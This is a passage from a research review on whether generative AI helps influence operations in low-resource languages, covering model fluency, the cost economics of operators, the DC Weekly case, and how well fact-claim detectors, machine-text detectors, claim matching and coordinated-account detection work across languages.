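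Older models are also weak in African languages. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, translation into African languages was notably harder than the other tasks. GPT-4.1 scored 73 for English but averaged 47 across 14 African languages. Quality varies by language, however, and a model can write relatively well in some that platforms have struggled to moderate, such as Amharic, Somali and Oromo. For *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers rated a model's language lessons in ten African languages and gave relatively high scores to the lessons in these three.

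For some dialects, the usable share is probably close to zero without adaptation. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) asked open models to produce words in the dialect of Mainz, a German city, from their definitions. The best model was right 1.5% of the time. Examples and automatically extracted rules helped, but accuracy never reached 10%. This test is harder than writing a post, because posts mostly use common words, while the dictionary used in the test has many unusual ones, such as a term for sour wine. Still, a model that knows so few dialect words would struggle to pass as a local.

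### Whether software can do the checking

If one model could check another's text, the operator could avoid paying a person to do it and still catch faulty text before publication. This doesn't work well yet in the languages where it would help most.

Sinanta and colleagues compared their speakers' ratings with those of a Google model. The model's ratings were close to the speakers' in Indonesian, but in Hitu it overrated the texts by 1.2 points out of 5, and its ranking of them bore little resemblance to the speakers' ranking. An operator who relied on the model to check Hitu texts would publish many bad ones without realizing it.

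*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) reports similar results for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Native speakers' average scores for different models ranged from 1.16 to 3.82, while AI judges' averages ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89. The AI judges agreed somewhat with speakers about grammar, but not significantly about whether the text was proper Bashkir. They ranked a version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, above a much newer Russian model that the speakers preferred.

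AI judges can be too strict as well as too generous. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, GPT-5.2 gave lower scores than native speakers did, and the two differed most in Yorùbá and isiZulu. An operator who cannot read the language has no way to tell whether the judge is rejecting usable posts or letting bad ones through.

### Company controls and open models

AI companies can also raise an operator's costs by refusing requests or closing accounts. Models have tended to refuse harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages, as the *MULTIDISIN Policy Report* also describes. But in the ROK-FORTRESS test discussed earlier, this gap had largely closed in the leading models.

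Closing accounts works only if the operator has no good alternative. Musser estimates that monitoring would have to catch about 4% of requests to make an operator go back to human writers. If an open model is nearly as good, the operator will switch to it, and monitoring will add little to the operator's costs.

The open models are further behind Gemini in small languages. In the round-trip test, the best open model passed 90% of the time on the well-resourced chains, compared with 97% for Gemini. On the African and South American chains, the best open model averaged 32% and Gemini 59%. Sinanta and colleagues left two open models out of their main experiment because early tests showed that they were much less fluent.

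Treating these pass rates as usable shares gives a rough estimate of what this gap is worth. In the earlier example, an operator would accept monitoring costs of less than 1 cent per generated post in the well-resourced languages, and almost 9 cents in the others, before switching to the open model. A company that monitors its models closely could therefore impose far higher costs on campaigns in small languages than on campaigns in English, if it can recognise propaganda in those languages. The advantage may not last, because open models are improving and the Swiss experiment shows that an expert can adapt one privately.

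### A fake news site before and after it adopted AI

Laboratory tests can't show whether real operators benefit from generative AI. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site that belonged to a Russian operation and used methods like CopyCop's. Until September 2023, the site copied articles from other sites, mainly RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and changed little beyond the name of the source. Around 20 September, it began rewriting articles with an OpenAI model. The researchers could date the change because the text stopped matching other sites and some articles still contained notes from the model.

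The study covers 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After switching to generative AI, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its more active period before the switch. It also covered a wider range of subjects, partly because AI could translate Russian state media and give mainstream American reports a hostile slant. The model also scored source articles for importance, so it may have saved time choosing stories as well as rewriting them.

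To test whether quality had suffered, the researchers showed articles about the war in Ukraine to 880 American adults. They used ten articles from before the switch and ten from after it. Readers found the site about equally credible before and after the switch. Articles from both periods made people more likely to agree with the author, and the small difference between the periods was not statistically significant.

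This is good evidence that AI did not harm the operation and probably helped it grow. Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes at the site around the same time, and they did not know what it cost to run. The site had been copying articles, not paying people to write original ones, so AI replaced a method that was already nearly free. People fluent in English had written the copied articles, so it was fairly hard for the AI articles to be equally credible.

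That result is for English, the language that models write best. A site in Hausa or Quechua that switched to AI might publish more but lose credibility. In a language with few news outlets, there is also less to copy, so the site's operator has more to gain from AI, even though the model writes the language less well.

As with CopyCop, the rewritten articles were mostly background for about a dozen invented stories. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one about Ukraine's president buying luxury yachts.

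### Falling prices and the costs that remain

In 2023, Musser estimated that a short post from GPT-4, then OpenAI's most powerful model, cost about a quarter of a cent to generate. Models of similar ability now cost much less.

Lower generation prices make little difference to an operator who checks every post. If the cost of generation in the example fell by nine-tenths, a usable post would still cost 20 cents, because nearly all of that pays for the checker. Lower prices matter more to operators who publish without checking. They also make better models affordable. Switching to a model that produces usable posts 50% of the time instead of 10% cuts the cost of a usable post by four-fifths, which is more than the operator would save if the worse model were free.

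Text is also only part of a campaign's budget. Musser points out that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. If accounts and distribution cost $3.00 per post, for example, cutting the cost of the text from $1.00 to $0.20 lowers the total from $4.00 to $3.20, a saving of only a fifth. Cheaper text also would not have reduced what the Moldovan network paid people to post, unless it had stopped using real people.

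Reach and local knowledge may be more expensive in a small language than in a large one. People in a small community are more likely to know each other, and strangers have to explain where they come from. A campaign has to know which politician people distrust, which nickname they use and which old quarrel still matters, and little of this may be online for a model to learn. For this reason, Schroeder and colleagues expect campaigns in Africa to combine people and AI. Local strategists, influencers and speakers would supply context, credibility and access to platforms, while models would supply translation, variety and volume. They found no clear evidence that fully autonomous networks of AI agents were running campaigns at scale.

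Cheaper text may do more to increase the number of operators than to help the existing ones. An investigator at Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, said in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell influence services. A small firm that could never have employed a Somali speaker can now offer a client posts in Somali. The posts may be poor, and both the firm and the client may be unable to tell.

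### Whether a shortage of propaganda ever held campaigns back

Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. False content was already plentiful, and most people saw little of it. Those who read a lot of it sought it out, often because they were strongly partisan or distrusted institutions. Because attention is limited, making false content cheaper to produce need not lead people to consume more of it.

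Influence operations could already produce volume without AI by posting one message from many accounts, a tactic that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls CopyPasta. AI can reword each copy, which makes the campaign harder to spot. At its height, the Internet Research Agency had about 400 people and published almost 1,000 items a week, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, or two to three items per person. Five full-time writers could have produced them all at five posts an hour, the slowest rate in Musser's range. The count may be incomplete, but it suggests that most of the agency's work was something other than writing.

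Kucharavy and colleagues think small languages are different. Speakers of Walliserdeutsch use the dialect to recognise one another online, and hardly any outsiders can write it. In their view, this protected the community from impersonation, and AI now threatens that protection. If they are right, the supply of text did limit campaigns in such languages, and cheap text could have a larger effect there than in English.

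They did not measure how much disinformation had circulated in the dialect before, so it is an assumption, though a reasonable one, that the language barrier had protected its speakers. It would also have protected them only from outsiders. The Myanmar army had plenty of Burmese speakers, and both sides in Ethiopia's war had people who could write in the languages they needed. AI saves such operators some labour. It makes a greater difference to foreign governments or hired firms that have no speakers, but these operators are also the least able to check the text.

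Much of a false story's effect also depends on what else people read. The *MULTIDISIN Policy Report* points out that Ireland already receives falsehoods from the United States and Britain without any delay for translation, so a false story in Irish adds little to what Irish speakers can see in English. People who read only Quechua or Tigrinya don't get falsehoods from abroad in the same way, so text in their language might expose them to a story they would otherwise have missed. A claim in a small language can also seem local and therefore trustworthy, even to someone who could have read it in English.

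Pravda's Irish site and CopyCop's Kiswahili site show that operators will now produce text in languages they previously ignored, but there is no good evidence that many people read either. Measuring the effect of cheap text would require data on what speakers of small languages read and share before and after it arrives, rather than counts of what operators publish.

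## Detecting false claims and machine-written text across languages

A platform that wants to catch propaganda in a small language can use software to judge whether a post is false or whether a machine wrote it, but neither judgment implies the other. CopyCop fills its sites with real news that a language model has rewritten. Much of that text is true, so even a perfect detector of false claims would miss it. A perfect detector of machine-written text would catch it, but would miss the Myanmar army's false claim that Rohingya villagers had burned down their own houses, because people wrote that claim.

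### How each kind of detector works

Developers train a detector of false claims by fine-tuning a language model on statements that fact-checkers have rated false, along with true statements. The detector scores a new statement by its wording. Most detectors don't check statements against other sources, so they can learn only which subjects, phrases or styles false stories tend to have. They might give an accurate report of a real invasion the same score as the false Amharic posts about the port of Assab.

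Developers can train a detector of machine-written text the same way, using examples written by people and by machines. A zero-shot detector instead uses a language model to calculate how likely that model would have been to produce each word in the text. Language models generate text by selecting likely words, so their text is usually more predictable than human writing, and the detector flags text that is unusually predictable. This works only if the scoring model was trained on enough text in the language. A model trained on little Kazakh will rate most Kazakh text as unpredictable, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

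If its training data is badly chosen, a detector meant to find false claims can learn to find machine-written text instead. In *PolyTruth*, Gouliev, Wang and Waters (2025) tested five multilingual models on about 60,000 statements in more than 25 languages, and the best classified 87.1% correctly. The false statements came from European fact-checkers, but an OpenAI model wrote most of the true ones, so a detector could have scored well by recognising that model's style. It could also have learned to label denials as true, because in five of the paper's six sample pairs the true statement is a denial, such as a finance ministry saying that no new tax is planned. The 87.1% therefore doesn't show how well the models recognise false claims.

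### The BLUFF benchmark

*BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of both tasks. It contains 201,279 samples in 78 languages, 20 of them high-resource and 58 low-resource. The samples include 122,836 human-written texts in 57 languages from fact-checking organisations. The other 78,443 are true and false news items in 71 languages that 19 language models wrote, edited or translated.

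Scores are in macro-F1, the average of each category's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. A detector therefore can't score well by ignoring a rare category. Suppose 90 of 100 stories are true and a detector labels all of them true. It is right 90% of the time, but its F1 is about 95 for true stories and 0 for false ones, so its macro-F1 is about 47.

Lucas and colleagues fine-tuned ten multilingual models to tell true from false. They trained each model once on English alone and once on all the languages together. They also tried BLUFF-trained models on other researchers' datasets. The table shows the ten-model average and the results for five of the models:

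| Model | English training: high- / low-resource | All-language training: high- / low-resource | Other datasets, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten | 81.9 / 72.0 | 84.7 / 81.0 | |
| LaBSE | 96.8 / 94.9 | 97.8 / 96.6 | 47.5 |
| mDeBERTa | 96.1 / 88.0 | 98.3 / 90.4 | 67.3 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 93.5 / 84.5 | 94.3 / 94.2 | 46.8 |
| mBERT | 86.5 / 75.8 | 95.6 / 94.2 | 64.3 |
| XLM-100 | 47.2 / 38.6 | 70.0 / 65.2 | 28.2 |

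Models trained only on English scored an average of 9.9 points lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Training on all the languages cut this gap to 3.7 points, mostly by raising the low-resource scores. So a company that collects examples in many languages can remove much of the difference, at least on material like BLUFF's. Results varied a lot between models, though. LaBSE had almost no gap even when trained only on English. Another model's scores fell from above 80 to below 50 when it was trained on all the languages, which looks more like a failed training run than an effect of language.

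The paper's abstract reports a gap of up to 25.3 points between high-resource and low-resource languages. That figure comes from XLM-100, one of the weakest models in the study, on a harder task with eight categories, based partly on whether a person, a machine or both had produced a false story. XLM-100 scored 53.5 in high-resource languages and 28.2 in low-resource ones, while guessing would score 12.5. The best model had a gap of 10.7 points on the same task.

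Script made a large difference too. Models averaged 68.8 on other languages in the script they were trained on, and 52.4 on languages in different scripts. Models trained on Latin-script languages averaged 77 on Cyrillic-script languages but only 47 on Arabic-script ones. Other factors must also matter, because scores on Arabic-script languages stayed between 30 and 47 whichever script the models had trained on, including Arabic. The effect of script is also hard to separate from that of language family, because languages that share a script often belong to the same family, and transfer within a family beat transfer between families by about 15 points.

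Surprisingly, after training on all the languages, each of the nine models tested was better at telling human from machine text in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. LaBSE, for example, scored 93.2 in low-resource languages and 88.7 in high-resource ones. One possible reason is that language models write badly in low-resource languages, which makes their text easier to spot. Another is that 20 of the 58 low-resource languages have no original human-written samples in BLUFF, so a detector could do well in those languages just by recognising the language and labelling the text machine-written.

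The detectors also performed poorly on text that people and machines had produced together. With four categories (human, machine, machine-translated and mixed), mBERT trained on English scored 80.6 in high-resource languages and 57.2 in low-resource ones. Models mostly confused mixed text with fully machine-written text. Many real campaigns produce mixed text, since an operator may have a model draft a post and then correct it by hand.

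### The fall on unfamiliar data

The last column of the table matters most to a platform, because the posts it has to judge will not resemble BLUFF. Lucas and colleagues tested their models on 36,612 samples from 28 other sources, in 53 languages. The best, mDeBERTa, scored only 67.3 overall, with 65.1 in high-resource languages and 59.5 in low-resource ones. (Macro-F1 for a combined set is not the average of its parts, so it can exceed both.)

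After training on all the languages, mDeBERTa averaged about 94 on BLUFF, with a gap of under 6 points between high- and low-resource languages. Its score dropped by about 27 points on the new data. LaBSE fell further, from 97 to 47.5, which is roughly what guessing would give. Lucas and colleagues recommend LaBSE for deployed detectors because of its high scores and small gap on BLUFF, but its result on their own outside test is a good reason to ignore that advice.

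The models probably learned features of BLUFF that have little to do with truth. Its machine-made true stories started from articles in reputable outlets such as the BBC, and its false ones from articles in outlets with poor reputations. A model that learned to tell the two kinds of outlet apart would do well on BLUFF but badly elsewhere. In this test, four of the nine models did better in low-resource languages than in high-resource languages, which suggests that unfamiliar data was a bigger problem than scarce data.

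BLUFF also includes seven models that answered a prompt without any training on the task. The best scored about 65 in both groups of languages, and nearly all scored lower than random guessing would on the eight-way task. But none had more than 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Leading models are far larger, and some can search the web before answering, so these results are weak evidence of how they would perform.

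### Detectors of machine-written text beyond English

Few detectors of machine-written text support small languages. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, found that Turnitin, a widely used commercial service, covers seven languages but not Kazakh. Four competitors don't list Kazakh either. Anyone can download a free detector to check Kazakh text, but nobody had measured how often such tools mislabel human-written Kazakh as machine-written.

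Ozaman collected 3,811 Kazakh passages that had been online before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so that a modern chatbot could not have written them. They came from encyclopedias, news sites, other webpages and student essays. He compared them with text from nine generators, including two language models built in Kazakhstan. These are the results for five public detectors trained on English, one zero-shot detector and one fine-tuned on Kazakh:

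| Detector | Human passages flagged | Human 50-word excerpts flagged | Machine passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMR | 81.4% | 14.2% | 52.2% |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 82.0% | 68.6% |
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 87.6% | 35.2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 11.8% | 9.9% | 19.6% |
| HC3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Binoculars (zero-shot) | 0.8% | 3.0% | 50.3% |
| mDeBERTa (fine-tuned) | 7.6% | 24.4% | 100% |

TMR flagged human writing more often than machine writing, and HC3 flagged nothing. If 5% of texts were machine-written, people would have written 97% of the texts TMR flagged and 93% of those Fakespot flagged. Changing the threshold, the score above which a detector flags a text, didn't help. When Ozaman set it so that a detector would flag about 1% of human passages, none of the five English-trained detectors caught more than 1.3% of machine passages.

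Fine-tuning on Kazakh greatly improved the detector, but if 5% of texts were machine-written, three of every five it flagged would still be human-written. A stricter threshold eliminated most of the false alarms, but the detector then caught only 47% of the text from one of the Kazakh-built models and 63% from the other. It had been trained on output from global models such as Gemini, which write differently from the local ones. The results on short excerpts are the most relevant to social media, where most posts are even shorter. Some of the errors on those excerpts arose because machine passages in the training data were shorter than human ones, so the detector had learned to treat brevity as a sign of machine writing.

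Kazakhstan is also moving from the Cyrillic to the Latin alphabet. Every detector failed on Kazakh text converted to the Latin alphabet unless software first changed it back, much as Zawgyi text had caused errors in Facebook's classifiers in Myanmar. Ozaman's final detector does this conversion and combines two methods. It flagged 0.9% of human passages as machine-written and caught 85% of text from familiar models, but only 61% of text from Kazakh-built ones. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because he chose the detector's settings after seeing test results. He also rechecked 52 of the human passages and rejected 19, mostly because they were cut off or read like machine translation. TMR still flagged 28 of the 33 good ones, so poor samples don't explain its failure.

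In larger studies, too, fine-tuned detectors do best in the languages they were trained on. In *DetectRL-X*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 detectors in eight languages: English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. The two best were fine-tuned classifiers, which averaged an F1 of about 95 across all the tests, while Binoculars averaged 68. In languages missing from their training data, however, the fine-tuned detectors' scores fell more than those of zero-shot detectors such as Binoculars, which dropped only from 76 to 74.

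That stability has limited use if a zero-shot detector scores poorly to begin with. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) tested existing zero-shot detectors in 18 languages and found that they largely failed in Chinese, Arabic, Greek and languages in Cyrillic script, and also in Czech and Polish, which use many accented letters. The likely cause is the way tokenizers split words, described earlier, which makes the probability of each fragment unstable. The paper proposes a rival detector, so poor results for the others helped its case, but the explanation fits what is known about tokenizers. Ozaman's results also support it, since Binoculars detected half of the Kazakh machine text with one scoring model and almost none with another.

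### How much disinformation machines write

In *Beyond speculation*, Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) used detectors to estimate how much real disinformation is machine-written. Their main source was MultiClaim, a collection of social media posts in many languages, each paired with a fact-check of its claim. They had about 25,000 posts for each year from 2021 to 2023. They fine-tuned two detectors on different data and counted a post as machine-written if one detector's result was certain and the other's did not rule it out.

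The flagged share rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Some of the flagged posts are certainly errors. The share that a detector flags depends on three numbers:

share flagged = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

The combined detector's recall ranged from 50% to 99% on five test sets, and its false-positive rate ranged from 0.25% to 5.8%. A false-positive rate of 0.93%, which is within that range, would be enough to account for every flagged post in 2021.

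Macko and colleagues conclude that at least 1.7% of the 2023 posts were machine-written. They base this estimate on the detector's lowest precision on the test sets, about 93%. But about half or more of the texts in those sets were machine-written, and precision would be far lower on real posts, because few of them are machine-written. Up to half of the posts flagged in 2023 could be human-written.

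The 2021 figure allows a safer estimate. The detector flagged no more than 0.93% of posts that year, so its false-positive rate cannot have been much higher. If that rate stayed the same, the formula gives a true share of about 1% to 4% in 2023, using false-positive rates from 0 to 0.93% and the measured range of recall. Machine-written posts had therefore probably become more common, but they were still a small minority. This assumes that changes in the mix of languages and platforms did not produce more false alarms.

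Comparisons between languages are less reliable. Over all years, the detectors flagged 4.7% of posts in Polish and 4.2% in French, more than in any other language with at least 1,000 posts. In a separate set of Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, they flagged over 10% of the French posts, about 4.7% of the English ones and under 0.5% of those in Arabic, Hebrew and Hindi. French writers may use AI more, or the detectors may make more mistakes in French. The low Arabic figure is partly due to the method. On test data, one of the two detectors had wrongly flagged more than 10% of human texts in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, so Macko and colleagues ignored its high-confidence results in those languages. This prevented many false alarms but must also have left some machine-written posts undetected.

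A fairer comparison would subtract the share that the detectors flagged in each language before ChatGPT existed. Even then, a high share in Polish would not show that operators were targeting Poland, because ordinary users also translate and edit their posts with AI.

In these results, whether a text looked machine-written also revealed little about whether it was true. In MultiClaim, the detectors flagged 1.36% of posts that fact-checkers had rated false and 0.76% of those rated true (only about six posts). Deleting every flagged post would have left nearly all of the false ones online. In a set of American election news, the detectors flagged 3.27% of fake articles and 2.61% of real ones.

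MultiClaim's posts end in March 2024, and language models have become much better and cheaper since then. Among posts on X about the American election, the share flagged as machine-written rose from 0.44% early in 2024 to 2.39% in November. The machine-written share of disinformation is probably higher today than in 2023, but there is no comparable measurement for a low-resource language.

### Comments that change the subject

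Some harmful comments contain no claim that a fact-checker could rate. For example, a commenter may reply to a post about an illness by telling readers which politicians to vote out. Krykoniuk, Hopkin-King and Roberts, researchers at Cardiff University, call this derailment. In *Developing a discourse space for analysing online discourse*, they studied 1,684 pairs of comments posted on 50 YouTube videos and rated each reply from 1 (fully on topic) to 5 (fully derailed). They also labelled 25 features of the replies, such as irony, personal attacks and arguments that don't follow. Derailing replies tended to share certain combinations of features, so the researchers concluded that software could learn to detect such replies.

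*Using LLMs to identify discourse derailment as a potential cue for disinformation* (2026) describes a system for detecting when someone changes the subject. A language model reads a comment and writes likely replies. The system compares these with the real reply, and a large difference suggests derailment. The system agreed with human raters almost as often as they agreed with one another.

In the newspaper article *AI is making disinformation harder to spot*, Roberts and Krykoniuk (2026) presented the method as a response to AI. It has an advantage over detectors that look for suspicious words, because an operator can easily have a model reword a post, but a post meant to steer a discussion towards politics still has to change the subject. However, people often go off topic for innocent reasons, and the system relied on different cues than people did, which introduced some bias. It is better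 suited to flagging threads for moderators than to removing comments.

In a small language, the method would work only as well as the model predicts normal replies. A model that cannot write a fluent sentence in Hitu is unlikely to predict how Hitu speakers answer one another, and it might misclassify code-mixed jokes or local references as derailment.

### Matching a post to an existing fact-check

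Claim matching software compares a new post with claims that fact-checkers have already examined and looks for one with the same meaning, even in another language. It therefore does not judge truth from style. If a Spanish fact-checker has debunked a vaccine rumour, a platform can use that work when the rumour appears in Quechua.

The software usually converts each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Developers train it on translations so that a sentence and its translation get similar lists. LaBSE, one of the models in BLUFF, does this for more than 100 languages. The software converts every fact-checked claim in advance. It then finds the claims closest to a new post and passes them to a person or a larger model to decide whether they match. Collections such as MultiClaim provide pairs of posts and fact-checks for training and testing these systems.

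Unlike a classifier's score, a match gives a moderator evidence to read. But similar texts can make different claims. A post about troops entering a port this week may be true even though it resembles a debunked story from last year. A post that quotes a rumour to refute it will also resemble the rumour.

The software can only find fact-checks that exist. Suppose that when there is a fact-check for a claim, the software finds it 90% of the time. If fact-checkers have covered 60% of the false claims that circulate in one language, the platform can match 54% of them. If they have covered 5% in another language, the platform can match 4.5%, and perfect software would raise that only to 5%.

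Macko and colleagues point out that even in well-served languages, fact-checkers can verify only a small sample of the most viral or suspicious claims. Small languages have fewer fact-checkers, and BLUFF's human-written texts come mainly from Europe and South Asia because many fact-checking organisations are there. Claim matching therefore works best against international rumours, which somebody has probably checked in a larger language, and worst against local ones. The accusations against Meareg Amare, the chemistry professor murdered in Ethiopia, concerned one man in one city, so fact-checkers in Madrid or Delhi would have had no reason to look into them.

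## Detecting coordinated accounts without reading the language

A person who runs fifty fake accounts will usually have them share the same links, hashtags or posts, often at about the same time. Software can look for this pattern without understanding the posts, a method researchers call coordination detection. It could help in smaller languages because software can compare web addresses and timestamps in the same way whether the posts are in Irish, Amharic or English.

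An early attempt to find suspicious accounts in a smaller language relied on their text instead. In *Detecting Social Media Manipulation in Low-Resource Languages* (2023), which reports work from 2020, Haider, Luceri and colleagues used tweets about the 2016 US election from 23,979 accounts that had posted in Tagalog to try to predict which accounts Twitter had suspended. Because they had little Tagalog text, they used a dictionary to link Tagalog words to patterns that software had learned from English tweets. The best version had a precision of 42% and a recall of 28%, for an F1 of about 35%. Flagging every account would have given an F1 of 47%, because Twitter had suspended 31% of them. The data contained only about one tweet per account, which is too little to judge an account by, and a similar classifier for English did no better.

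### Comparing what accounts share

Coordination detection usually has five steps:

1. Record what each account shares and when. The items can be links, hashtags, images or reposts.
2. Turn each account's record into a vector, a list of numbers with one place for every item in the data. Each number is how often the account shared that item.
3. Compare the vectors of every pair of accounts.
4. Link the pairs that are unusually similar.
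5. Examine the clusters that these links form.

The usual measure in the third step is cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for accounts with nothing in common to 1 for accounts that share the same items in the same proportions. If no account shares a link more than once, the formula is:

similarity = links in common ÷ √(A's links × B's links)

Suppose two accounts each share five links, four of them in common. Their similarity is 4 ÷ √(5 × 5) = 0.8. If the second account had shared 500 links, including the same four, the similarity would be only 4 ÷ √(5 × 500) = 0.08.

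Rare links should count for more, because two strangers can easily share the same famous news story but seldom the same obscure blog post. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) weight each item by ln(1 + N ÷ n), where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link shared by 5,000 gets a weight of 1.1, and one shared by ten gets 6.9. If the four links that both accounts shared in the example are popular and each account's fifth link is rare, the similarity drops from 0.8 to 0.09. If those four are rare and the fifth links are popular, it rises to 0.99.

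The timing of posts also provides evidence of coordination. Some methods count an item only if two accounts share it within a fixed period of each other, such as an hour. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) instead gives a shared item gradually less weight as the time between the two posts grows. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) also examines the app that sent each tweet. In 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021, some operators had used apps whose names imitated Twitter's own. Adding app use to the comparison of accounts improved detection modestly but consistently.

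### Similarity that arises by chance

Two very active accounts will share many of the same items even if their owners have never heard of each other. Silva and colleagues therefore calculate how similar each pair would be by chance. They assign items to accounts at random 100,000 times, keeping each account's level of activity and each item's popularity the same. They treat a pair as suspicious only if few of the random assignments make the two accounts as similar as they are in the real data.

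Accounting for how active two accounts are can reverse the conclusion about whether they are coordinated. In data that included a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of the random results for the less active pair were that similar, compared with more than 90% for the more active pair. The typical chance similarity was about 0.2 for two accounts that had each used ten hashtags, and above 0.9 for accounts that had used 500.

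Without a baseline, researchers can find coordination that isn't there. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) note that clustering software always returns groups, even when every account acts independently. They found tightly connected groups in data on 26 known operations, but in some cases the groups did not match the operation. They also describe earlier studies that suggested different states were coordinating their operations. When *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) added ordinary accounts for comparison, the statistical evidence for this disappeared.

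### Results on known operations

*Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) combines 26 campaigns that Twitter identified with 303,000 ordinary accounts that discussed similar topics at the same time. Most of the recent tests use this collection. Silva and colleagues tested nine of the campaigns, measuring the chance that a randomly chosen account from the operation looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the average was about 0.75. One Venezuelan operation scored 1.0 and a Cuban one 0.97, but four Iranian operations scored 0.76, 0.63, 0.60 and 0.34. The score of 0.34 means that ordinary accounts usually looked more suspicious than the operation's accounts.

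Operators' tactics probably explain much of this variation. In their 2025 tests on all 26 campaigns, Iannucci and colleagues found that methods based on a single kind of sharing often failed on campaigns that did not use it. Methods based on shared retweets, for example, missed Iranian campaigns. Combining several kinds of sharing was more reliable.

These studies report results by operation, not by language, so they do not show that the method works equally well in every language. Silva and colleagues tested nine operations, which did not include the smallest ones. They excluded accounts with too little activity, about half of the operations' accounts, and then excluded any operation with fewer than 50 accounts left. This removed operations involving Armenia, Bangladesh and Catalonia. The Bangladeshi operation had only nine accounts in the data that Pote and colleagues used.

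Small operations are harder to find for a mathematical reason. In their 2026 paper, Iannucci and colleagues estimate how strongly the members of a group must depart from chance before an exhaustive search can detect k coordinated accounts among n:

required signal = 2 × √(ln(n ÷ k) ÷ (k − 1))

Finding 100 coordinated accounts among 1,000 requires a signal of about 0.3. Finding ten requires about 1.4 among 1,000 accounts and 2.0 among 100,000. The formula is only a rough guide for groups this small, and practical searches need a stronger signal. But it suggests that the required signal depends much more on the number of coordinated accounts than on the number of accounts searched. Using four independent kinds of evidence, such as links, hashtags, replies and reposts, would halve the required signal.

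All of these operations predate ChatGPT. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested detectors on machine-written campaigns by adding fictional ones to real data from public Telegram channels in English and Russian. Detectors that relied on identical text, shared links or timing failed when a campaign's posts varied. A detector that compared the meaning of posts caught campaigns that posted often, even when they mixed the two languages. It struggled with those that posted less often, where an analyst who checked the ten channels it ranked most suspicious would have found at most one fake.

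This detector works much like claim matching, so it needs a model that understands the language. If operators use AI to vary everything except the message, detection that doesn't require reading the language loses most of its advantage for smaller languages. English and Russian are among the easiest languages for such a test, and the same detector might do much worse in Tigrinya or Quechua.

### Why small communities cause false alarms

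Speakers of a small language may have only a few news sites, broadcasters and public figures to follow. Suppose they have ten links to choose from in a week, and each person shares five at random. Two people would have 2.5 links in common on average, a similarity of 0.5. With 1,000 links to choose from, the average similarity would be 0.005.

Giving rare links more weight can make this worse. Suppose all 200 Irish-language accounts in a dataset share an article from the same site. If those accounts are compared only with one another, the article gets a weight of 0.7, because everybody shared it. In a dataset of 100,000 accounts in many languages, the same article gets a weight of 6.2 and looks like a rare link that 200 accounts are promoting together. Random shuffling across the whole dataset has the same flaw, because it assumes that an English speaker was just as likely to share the Irish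 article. A fairer test would compare speakers of a language with one another, though a very small community may not have enough accounts for that.

Timing can also mislead, because people in one country tend to be awake at the same hours and a method that ignores daily routines may treat them as synchronised. Iannucci and colleagues tried four definitions of chance, which allowed for different ordinary causes of similar timing, and their conclusions depended on which definition they used.

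The Telegram test provides some evidence of these false alarms. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the detector to catch 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign, it also flagged about 17% of the real channels. These were mainly channels that relayed the same sources or echoed one another, so the errors affected some political communities much more than others. Nobody seems to have measured whether speakers of small languages are also wrongly flagged in this way, but they would share sources and repeat one another for innocent reasons.

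### Where language comes back in

Fans who promote a singer, activists who organise a protest and a government's fake accounts can all produce the same kind of cluster. Iannucci and colleagues (2025) say a human analyst must decide which clusters are malicious. Coordinated accounts may also have no political purpose. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) studies Chinese-language accounts on Japanese-language X that repeatedly post the same wordings. An analyst who couldn't read the posts might mistake a group like this for a Chinese influence operation.

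Software can do some of this reading, but it is usually weaker in smaller languages. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection of Information Operations Users via Behavioral and Language Patterns* that methods based only on coordination are too simple, because members of an operation may not visibly coordinate. Their system looks for unusual posting times and uses a language model to assess whether each account's posts resemble those of an operation. It beat the alternatives on five known operations.

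Attributing a cluster to an operator takes other evidence. Facebook could connect the fake Honduran pages to the president's staff without reading Spanish because it had records of who administered them. Outside researchers don't have those records, so they depend more on what the accounts write, including foreign idioms, regional spellings and knowledge that only a local person would have.

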